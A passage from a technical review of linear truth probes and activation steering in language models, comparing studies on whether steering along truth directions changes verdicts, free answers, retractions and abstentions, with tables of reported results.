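| Training step | Correct completions | Rise in uncertainty (entropy) after false context | Probe AUROC for the context |
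|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

As in the toy model, memorization rises early and the other two measures keep growing after it slows down, but the phases overlap and nothing changes abruptly. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The check therefore supports the proposed incentive much better than the proposed mechanism, and they present the toy model as only one possible way the signal could arise.

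### Which parts of the model write the direction

Vicidomini looked for the components that build the truth direction in 14 small models, each with at most about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Granite families. At the full stop after each statement, Vicidomini found the direction along which matched true and false statements differ most, then measured what each component added to it. Nearly all the results come from one dataset of simple facts.

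In all 14 models, at the layer where truth was most readable, the attention step's output separated true from false statements better than the feed-forward step's output did. Measured along directions fitted in earlier layers, attention generally pushed true and false statements further apart, and the feed-forward step pushed them back together. Vicidomini then switched off one component at a time in the three layers after the most readable one and fitted a new direction to the result. The table gives the AUROC for four of the nine models in this test.

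| Model | Before the three layers | After them, unchanged | Feed-forward off | Attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Phi-2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Switching off the feed-forward step made truth more readable in all nine models, but the step does more than erase the truth signal. Removing only the part of its output that lies along the truth direction raised AUROC by just 0.014 on average. Removing everything except that part reduced AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 in three models, so later layers must use some of the rest. One exception to the erasure is the larger of the two Granite models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward units. Its feed-forward output favored the true side at the most readable layer.

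Attention carries the signal in the toy model too, but this is weak evidence for the toy mechanism. The feed-forward step works on each token separately, so information about the statement can reach a full stop only through attention, whatever the direction represents. The toy model also has no feed-forward step, so there is no opposition from that step to compare.

Two other results fit the co-occurrence account better. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs of common facts but 0.79 on the main dataset, where the model could complete only 32% of the facts. We would expect this if the signal depends on whether a statement matches memorized facts. Vicidomini fitted a separate direction for each of 33 kinds of fact and found that the angles between these directions were similar across all the models, including two trained without a larger teacher model. This suggests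 that the angles come from what the models learn from text, not from a shared teacher.

### The reliability of the text or the truth of the statement

The co-occurrence account would explain why a truth direction is useful, which bears on the requirement that a model use its beliefs. In the toy model, though, the signal helps predict whether the next claim in the same text will match the memorized facts. The direction could therefore represent whether the text is reliable rather than whether the statement is true. The toy data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the claims in each text are either both correct or both random.

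To judge a text, the model still needs memorized facts of its own to compare it with. After "France Rome Japan", it gives "Tokyo" a lower probability because Rome is not France's capital, even though it has memorized that Tokyo is Japan's. A reliability direction would then control how closely the model's output follows its memorized facts, but would not contain them. What the model has memorized could also be wrong, since a myth that appears more often in training than its correction would count as true.

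When Ravfogel and colleagues pushed Llama-3-8B's activations towards the true side, the correct language generally became more probable, even after false sentences. This doesn't settle the question, because a direction that marks the text as reliable could have the same effect as a direction for truth.

Other experiments indicate that models learn about reliability. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets, one of which was more accurate. The models learned to give the more accurate outlet's answers. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that probes on a Qwen and an OLMo model distinguished sound research methods from specious ones in new subject areas, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92. Probes for whether the reported statistics were possible were near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. These models seem to have a general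 signal for research that looks sound, but no comparable signal for whether its statistics are possible.

Some evidence points the other way. When Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, the direction separating false claims a character would accept from those it would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The probe's scores also predicted which false claims a character would defend when challenged. Characters defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. The correlation is weak, but it holds among claims by the same character, so differences in reliability between characters cannot explain it.

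A more direct test would mix true and false statements in one text. Suppose nine statements on other subjects come before a tenth about a fact the model has clearly memorized, such as "Paris is in France" or "Paris is in Japan". The first nine should hardly affect a belief about where Paris is. The table compares a signal for the share of true statements in the text with a signal for the truth of the last one.

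| First nine statements | Last statement | Share of true statements | Truth of the last statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1.0 | 1 |
| True | False | 0.9 | 0 |
| False | True | 0.1 | 1 |
| False | False | 0.0 | 0 |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. If a probe fitted to single statements scored the false statement after nine true ones above the true statement after nine false ones, its direction would mainly reflect the reliability of the text. The opposite ranking would mean that it mainly reflects whether the statement itself is true.

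von Klinski and colleagues ran part of this test in their work on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They filled prompts with wrong answers, which made another wrong answer more likely than a right one, and checked whether probes still scored the right answer higher. They also built tests that set truth against a character's beliefs and against following instructions. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all of them after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction. So a direction can follow the truth of an answer even when the text before it is full of errors. But these prompts also contained a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, so the model had a reason for the errors other than an unreliable source. Plain text with unexplained mistakes would be a closer match to the situation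 in which, on the co-occurrence account, the direction arises.

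## Steering along truth directions and what changes in the answers

Researchers use steering to test whether a truth direction meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement for beliefs. They push the model's activations along that direction and look for an effect. They look in different places, and an effect in one does not guarantee an effect in another.

Suppose a researcher pushes a model's activations over the false statement "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" towards the true end of a truth direction. The push might change only a probe's reading. It might make the model label the statement TRUE. Or it might change the model's later answers, so that it translates "ensalada de fruta" on a menu as "goat salad". A change in later answers is the best evidence of belief, because a person who believed the statement would make the same mistake.

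A change in the probe's reading can be trivial. If h is the activation and w the probe's direction, then after a push of size α the probe's score is

w · (h + αw) = w · h + α|w|²

Adding αw to an activation raises the score of a linear probe with direction w by α|w|², regardless of what the rest of the model does with the new activation. The score is informative about the model's response only if it is measured at a different token or a later layer.

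### Effects that only a probe detects

A probe can read a signal that plays no part in the model's answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of a model feed a probe and which feed the model's output, for four concepts that include the truth of Marks and Tegmark's statements. Switching off the parts that fed only the probe made its score collapse but almost never changed the output. Switching off the parts that fed only the output changed the generated text every time and hardly moved the probe's score.

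Schouten and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B a premise and a hypothesis from school science questions, such as a pair about winter and short days in New York. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations along a truth direction at the premise's label ("correct" or "incorrect") and the full stop after it. They then used a probe to read the probability that the hypothesis was true. Because they hadn't edited the activations over the hypothesis, any change there had to come from the model's own processing.

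Steering a supporting premise towards false lowered the probability of the hypothesis, and steering a contradicting premise towards false raised it, as expected. The largest change was about ten percentage points. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, relabeling a supporting premise as incorrect lowered the probe's probability by 31 to 34 points, so steering was perhaps a third as effective as changing the text.

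This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another, which is part of what a belief does. But the researchers measured the effect with the same probe direction they had steered along, and the experiment does not show whether the model's answers would also have changed.

### Verdicts of true or false

Marks and Tegmark measured how steering changed the model's verdicts. They steered the activations over the statement's last word and full stop, where their experiment with Chicago and Toronto had suggested that the model stores the statement's truth. They did not steer the activations at the end of the prompt, which had also affected the verdict, because those already encode the output. Converting them directly into word predictions gives words such as "true" and "TRUE".

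They also had to decide how hard to push. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, the push turns the average false statement into the average true one. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for true and false statements, the push is

θ = [w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |w|²] w

For the mean-difference direction, θ is μ⁺ − μ⁻. A logistic-regression direction usually lies at an angle to μ⁺ − μ⁻, which makes its push shorter. In the invented example with famous and obscure cities, the mean-difference push is (2, 0) and the logistic-regression push is (1, −1), which is about 30% shorter. So when logistic regression steers less well in this experiment, the smaller push may be part of the reason.

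The model then read two labeled examples followed by a statement about a Spanish word, and the researchers recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They added θ to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. For false statements, the size of the effect is

(steered false average − unsteered false average) / (true average − unsteered false average)

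For example, if the unsteered averages are −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means steering did not change the average, and an effect of 1 means the steered model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones. A matching formula covers true statements.

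| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
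| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

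Steering along directions fitted to statements about cities or numbers changed the model's TRUE/FALSE answers about Spanish words, which suggests that those answers depend on something general. The statements used to fit the directions had no labeled examples before them, so the directions can't simply reflect preparation to output TRUE or FALSE.

The mean-difference direction steered the 13B model far better than the logistic regression direction, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The logistic regression push was shorter, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Schouten and colleagues gave every push the same length and logistic regression still had the smaller effect. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that the directions that best detect truthfulness in newer models steer weakly.

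The two-direction equation for negation helps explain the effect of adding opposite statements. A direction fitted only to affirmative city statements is G + P, where G tracks truth and P reverses under negation. The Spanish statements are affirmative too, so either part could have changed the verdicts. Adding negated city statements cancels P, and the effect on false statements rose from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. G therefore seems to account for much of the effect.

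In the 13B model, adding opposite statements to the number comparisons cut the steering effect from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probes more accurate on Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising, but the way they scaled the steering vector may explain it. In that model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions, so P, the part that flips between opposites, is longer than G, the part they share. Adding opposites cancels P and leaves only a small difference between the true and false averages, so the push is weak. In the 70B model, the two kinds of statement separate in the same direction, and the effect barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.66.

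The last two rows of the table are a problem for any claim that truth alone drives the verdicts. Steering with the mean difference between likely and unlikely nonfactual text made the models call false statements TRUE about as well as most of the truth directions did. The truth directions were clearly better only at making the models call true statements FALSE, most of all in the 70B model, where they scored 0.89 to 1.03 and the text-probability direction scored 0.27. The true Spanish statements also tend to be more probable than the false ones, so the verdicts may depend partly on how probable the text is. Among the negated versions, the false statements tend to be more probable, so repeating the experiment on them would separate the effect of truth from that of text probability.

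In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control a model's verdicts, instead of fitting directions to labeled activations. They asked five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They optimized a vector so that adding it would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, deleting it would make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither change would affect replies to unrelated instructions. In each model, a single vector reversed between 98.6% and 100% of correct answers.

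They also looked for sets of up to five such vectors, all at right angles to one another, whose positive mixtures would have the same effect. Mixtures of five reversed at least 97% of correct answers in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, but 65% in Qwen2.5-3B and 27% in Gemma-2-2B. A model that guessed after the edit would reverse about half of its correct answers, so the smaller models' results for larger sets are poor evidence of control.

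Several independent steering directions can all act on a single truth signal. Suppose later layers compute that signal by adding the first two numbers of an activation. Steering along (1, 0) would then work as well as steering along (0, 1), because both change the same sum.

The vectors may represent agreement, or just the word "Yes", rather than truth, because such vectors would meet the same conditions. The vectors worked best at the last token of the prompt, where Marks and Tegmark had found activations that encode the output. One could check by asking the models whether each statement is false. Steering along a truth direction should then produce "No", while steering along an agreement direction should still produce "Yes".

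### Answers to open questions

The best-known attempt to change a model's free answers dates from 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) started from a gap in LLaMA-7B of about 40 percentage points between how well probes identified truthful answers to TruthfulQA and how often the model wrote them. They fitted a probe to the output of each attention head, and the best was 83.3% accurate. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the output x of each of the 48 heads with the best probes by

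x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's mean-difference direction, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α was 15. This is a very large push, because if truthful and untruthful answers follow bell-shaped distributions, 83% probe accuracy implies that their averages are less than two standard deviations apart.

A model trained to judge TruthfulQA answers scored each one for truthfulness and for whether it was informative. The combined score is the product of the two averages.

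| Model | Truthful | Truthful after steering | Combined score | Combined score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

Li and colleagues fitted the directions for Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, on half of the questions and tested on the other half. For LLaMA-7B itself, they used only 5% of the questions.

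In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, truthfulness depended on the steering direction. A random direction left it almost unchanged at 32.3%, while contrast-consistent search reached 34.7%, logistic regression 36.3% and the mean difference 45.1%. Putting example answers in the prompt instead gave 49.5%, about the same as steering.

Steering also made answers less informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the model gave this reply more often as the steering got stronger. Vicuna's informativeness, calculated by dividing its combined score by its truthfulness, fell from about 93% to 84%. The gains in truthfulness were much smaller when measured only by whether the model gave a truthful answer a higher probability than the listed false ones. By this measure, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. The same directions raised it from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions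 and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

It is unclear whether editing a belief would produce these gains. If the direction represented whether the text so far is true, steering towards true would make the model more confident in whatever it had just written, including mistakes. The gains fit better with the co-occurrence account, in which the direction represents how reliable the text is, because a model that treats its own text as reliable should continue it with accurate claims. Steering might also make the model more cautious, which would help on TruthfulQA because the right answer is so often "no".

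Later work has weakened the original interpretation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B with 16 heads. With the original steering method, heads chosen by probes did much better than random ones, as Li and colleagues would predict. Wang and Veitch then used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to optimize the edit for each set of heads. The optimized edits worked about as well at random heads as at the chosen heads, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited single heads picked at random, five of the 24 were enough on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

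So a successful edit at some location is very weak evidence that the model stores truth there. The result does less to undermine the truth directions, because a trained edit can teach the model a new behavior, whereas a mean difference comes only from activations the model already had. When Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed answers, the heads chosen by probes also kept a slight advantage.

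The method's gains also look smaller in other tests. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), it raised the truthfulness of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA only from 56.4% to 57.6%, as scored by GPT-5.1. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) describes a probe-free method that outperforms it on TruthfulQA in Llama-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B-chat.

Ying and colleagues tested directions on questions unrelated to the data they came from. They took 1,024 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the feed-forward output at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how the margin changed:

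margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The 14 domain-specific directions widened the margin by 0.05 on average, and the domain-general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both changes are small. If the correct answer was twice as probable as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it 2.1 times as probable, and a change of −0.07 makes it about 1.9 times.

Steering changed the model's confidence but rarely its answer, and the effects were larger where the model was already confident. In the tenth of questions with the widest margins, domain-specific directions widened the margin by about 0.10 and the general one narrowed it by about 0.11. In the tenth where the model did worst and favored the wrong answer, neither had much effect. The helpful directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left that of the correct answer unchanged.

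Ying and colleagues think the general direction may have failed because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm, which supports this. If they are right, the general direction detects truth well across many kinds of statement but is a poor candidate for the state that guides factual answers.

### Taking back an answer

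A model that believes its answer is wrong should sometimes say so. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." They kept the wrong answers that each model could recognize as wrong when asked a separate question, such as where the politician was born. Then they let the model continue writing after its answer. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and dataset.

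To find out why the rate was so low, Yang and Jia fitted truth probes to three other question-answering datasets and applied them to the models' answers. The probes were better at predicting whether a model would take back an answer than whether the answer was correct. Yang and Jia concluded that a model stands by a wrong answer because its activations represent the answer as right at that moment.

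They tested this by steering with the mean difference from the same three datasets, only at the last token of the answer. Steering towards false made the models take back more than 70% of all their answers, while steering towards true brought that rate close to zero.

Steering worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped right after answering 74% of the time. Steering towards false cut this to 0.2%, and steering towards true raised it to 99%. When the model continued, it tended to write out the person's birthplace or profession, which could expose the mistake. Steering therefore changed the model's reasoning as well as its final verdict, so of the steering results, this is the closest to the mistake with the menu.

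To check that steering did more than change whether the model kept writing after an answer, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer, which forced the model to continue. Steering towards false still raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B took back from 57% to 97%. But only half of the answers it took back were wrong, compared with 83% before steering. The model was rejecting right and wrong answers alike, as it should after a belief edit that makes it treat even a correct answer as false.

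The same behavior could also come from a signal for how committed the model is to its answer, whether or not the answer is true. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) steered Qwen3-4B along the direction separating right answers that it kept when a user objected from those it gave up. Strong steering cut the rate at which the model abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change. In OLMo-2-7B, the direction worked no better than a random one. Tran's finding that a probe's score rises when a user merely repeats a question also fits a commitment signal.

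Yang and Jia's fine-tuning experiment favors belief a little more. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to say whether each of its answers was correct. The fine-tuned model took back 85% of its wrong answers, and 78% of the answers it took back were wrong. The original probes now matched the correctness of the answers more closely, and the original steering vectors still controlled the model. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether a model uses a representation by checking whether truer beliefs go with better performance, and here they did. However, a signal for commitment could also have come to track correctness, because the training rewarded the model for standing by its right answers.

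Yang and Jia also tested steering on mathematics problems. When Llama-3.1-8B made a mistake partway through a solution, they steered the model towards false at that token. It then reached the right answer in 20% of these cases. But they had already located the mistakes, so the steering also gave the model information about where each mistake was.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers have made reasoning models more accurate by steering along directions for habits such as reflection. To test whether steering along a direction for correctness itself would help, they trained a model with 3 million parameters on number puzzles. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, backtrack, and then find 10 × 50 − 75. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the final answer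 would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering with the probe directions, mean differences or vectors optimized to produce correct answers did not consistently improve the model's solutions.

This is weak evidence against a belief-like state. Convincing someone that they are on the right track does not tell them which numbers to multiply, and it may stop them from checking. If the direction works as a belief, steering towards "wrong track" should make the model backtrack more often, even if it doesn't solve more puzzles, so the test should measure backtracking rather than accuracy. The same caution applies to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), where steering for confidence barely changed accuracy.

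### Why some effects are large and others small

| Experiment | Model | Source of the direction | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schouten and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Labeled hypotheses with premises | Probe's reading of a later sentence | At most about 10 points |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | City statements and negations | TRUE or FALSE verdicts | 85% to 97% of the full shift |
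| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Optimized on the verdicts | "Yes" or "No" verdicts | 100% reversed |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Other TruthfulQA questions | Truthfulness of free answers | 31.6% to 49.1% |
| Yang and Jia | Llama-3.1-8B | Three other question sets | Whether the model takes back its answer | Over 70%, or almost never |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Several kinds of truth | Margin for the correct answer | +0.05 or −0.07 |
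| Nwadike and colleagues | 3 million parameters | Solutions to the same puzzles | Correctness of solutions | No consistent gain |

Most of the variation in steering effects comes from which outcome is measured. Effects are large when the model has two options, such as TRUE or FALSE, or stopping or continuing, and steering favors one of them. They are small when the model has to produce a particular fact. A single vector added in the same way to every question contains no information about which politician was born in New York. It can only lead the model to make more use of what it already represents, which would explain why Ying and colleagues saw almost no effect on questions the model was getting wrong.

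Differences between models explain less of the variation in steering effects than they seem to. Yang and Jia found one of the largest effects in Llama-3.1-8B, and Ying and colleagues found one of the smallest in the same model. The model therefore cannot explain the gap, though part of it may come from the two studies steering at different places in the model. Model size does matter for verdicts, since steering controlled them less well in the smallest Qwen and Gemma models.

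The choice of comparison can also make a steering effect look larger or smaller. Li and colleagues' gains look large compared with steering along a random direction, but ordinary compared with a prompt that includes examples. Random directions can change answers too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering along directions that predict a model's final answer before it starts to reason reversed more answers than steering along orthogonal control vectors, but the controls also reversed a fair number, especially in smaller models. A better probe need not give better steering. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), a more flexible truth probe raised probe accuracy from 78% to 84%, but Qwen3-1.7B's steered accuracy on school mathematics was 82.2% with it and 82.9% without it.

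*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reaches the most favorable overall verdict. It applies all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Accuracy was strong in large models, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed later behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that were consistent across domains, and coherence was moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case, on some standard accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, an undemanding form of the functional account.

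This verdict is compatible with the weaker results because the use requirement can be easy or hard to meet. If steering only has to change the model's next behavior reliably, the experiments on verdicts and on taking back answers meet the requirement. If the changed state also has to combine with the model's other information, as in the menu example, the evidence is thin. Schouten and colleagues found such an effect from one sentence to another, but it was small and they measured it only with a probe. Successful steering at single heads is also hard to interpret, since Wang and Veitch found that editing a head can control truthfulness even when a probe finds little information about truth there.

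## Why a direction that reads truth well may steer poorly

In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the mean difference steered LLaMA-2-13B much better than logistic regression, partly for a statistical reason. The vector that best separates true statements from false ones is often not the best one for steering, which requires changing the activation in a way that later layers respond to.

### What the best classifier discounts

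Suppose an activation has two numbers. On average, true statements exceed false ones by 1 on the first number and by 3 on the second, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 3). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, perhaps because the second also depends on the topic. If both classes are bell-shaped with the same spread and the two numbers vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance:

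w = (1/1, 3/9) = (1, 1/3)

Real activations have thousands of components that vary together, so dividing by the variance becomes multiplying by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

| Vector | Gap between average true and false scores | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, (1, 1/3) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Mean difference, (1, 3) | 10 | 9.06 | 0.78 |

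The mean difference produces a bigger gap between the average scores of true and false statements, but the scores overlap more because it gives most weight to the number that varies most for reasons unrelated to truth.

Steering with the mean difference adds (1, 3), which turns the average false activation into the average true one. Steering the same distance along the classifier's direction adds (3, 1), which moves the first number three times as far as true and false statements differ on it, on average, and the second only a third as far. The classifier's push therefore has a third of the mean difference's effect if later layers take truth from the second number, and three times its effect if they take it from the first. The statistics explain why the two vectors differ, but they don't guarantee that the mean difference steers better.

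### Truthfulness at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker measured both jobs in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They tested a whole family of directions between the classifier and the mean difference:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix, so every variance increases by λ. In the example, w_λ points along (1/(1 + λ), 3/(9 + λ)). At λ = 0 this is the classifier's direction. At λ = 5, the average of the two variances, the second entry is about 1.3 times the first. As λ grows, this ratio approaches 3, its value for the mean difference.

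They fitted the directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to that of the most probable false one. Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

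The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on truthfulness and on a second concept, review sentiment, with λ near the average variance. The table gives the results for truthfulness. The steering effect is the factor by which steering raised the probability of the true answer relative to the strongest alternative.

| Model | AUROC of the best probe | Gain from the mean difference | Gain from the direction near the best probe | Probe's effect as a share of the mean difference's, on the log scale |
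|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.96 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.96 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 0.97 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 64% |

In Gemma, the mean difference steered the model even though it was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of only 0.60. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

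The size of the gap is less certain. The steering prompts included an instruction to answer carefully, which the probes' texts lacked. When Sadeghi and Becker used one template for both, the probe's effect was 29% of the mean difference's in LLaMA and 19% in Qwen. It was 130% in Gemma, mainly because the mean difference lost most of its effect there. The directions also came from the same dataset as the test questions. In addition, a change in the margin may not change the answer.

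Geometry explains much of the gap. The directions at the classifier end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and with the side effect held fixed, they could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as the mean difference. If only movement along the mean difference counts, the probe's share should have been 38% in LLaMA and 33% in the other two models. These predictions are roughly right for LLaMA and Qwen but too low for Gemma.

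The layer matters even more for steering than the choice of vector. In LLaMA, the best probe's AUROC was 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.94 at layer 28. But steering along the mean-difference direction multiplied the true answer's advantage by 1.58 at layer 10 and by only 1.01 at layer 28. An experimenter who picked a late layer because the probe worked there would have found almost no steering effect.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

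Sadeghi and Becker's third concept was whether the model could reach a correct answer, which is different from truth. They asked each model 4,000 questions, many about little-known films and people, and collected six answers to each, with "I don't know" allowed. To compute the "unknown" direction, they took the average activation for questions with no correct answer among the six and subtracted the average for the rest. The model declined to answer most questions in the first group, so the direction mainly separates questions it will decline from questions it will get right.

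They called an error uncertain if the model repeated its wrong first answer in at most two of the five other samples, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. The table shows the rise in abstentions in percentage points.

| Questions and push | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction with the same side effect | 7 | 9 | 1 |
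| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The push rarely produced correct answers. On questions where the first answer was wrong but another sample was right, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers in the three models. A random push corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the few corrections were probably cases where the right and wrong answers were nearly tied and any disturbance could change the result. Unlike abstaining, correcting an answer requires a particular fact.

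For this concept, the best probe steered 73% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference. The conflict between reading and steering therefore varies by concept.

### How a probe picks up directions the model does not use

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a further way for a probe to go wrong. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number, and they did not study truth. Their main target was a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

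weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activation and the target, σ² is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σ/√n if the target has a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, dividing by σ² turns this into a weight of about 1/(σ√n), which grows as σ shrinks.

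The made-up directions below show the effect with their 8,000 examples and a penalty of 10,000, which worked best for them in steering.

| Direction | σ | Covariance with the target | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to birth year | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Unrelated, large variation | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated, tiny variation | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

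Without the penalty, the last direction gets seven times as much weight as the one that carries the information. The penalty nearly removes it.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the model used a probe's direction by taking pairs of people born in different decades. They copied the part of one person's activation along that direction into the other's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalized probe, the same as with no edit. It was 7.1 with the penalized probe and 6.4 with a direction they had trained to make such edits work. The penalized probe was 26 degrees from that trained direction, while the unpenalized one was almost perpendicular to it, at 85 degrees. Too large a penalty made the edits less accurate again.

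Testing the unpenalized birth-year probe on new people would have revealed its problem, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But the same test would have missed the problem in the researchers' other experiment, on a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process. The probe's target in that experiment was a probability distribution over three hidden states, which they call a belief state, though it has nothing to do with the truth of statements. The unpenalized probe predicted new data about ten times more accurately than the penalized one, yet edits along it still did almost nothing.

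If the target is a true/false label, this penalized regression produces exactly the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested, and the direction approaches the mean difference as the penalty grows. Their results are therefore consistent with those of Emneby and colleagues. However, most truth probes use logistic regression, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Readable from the start of training

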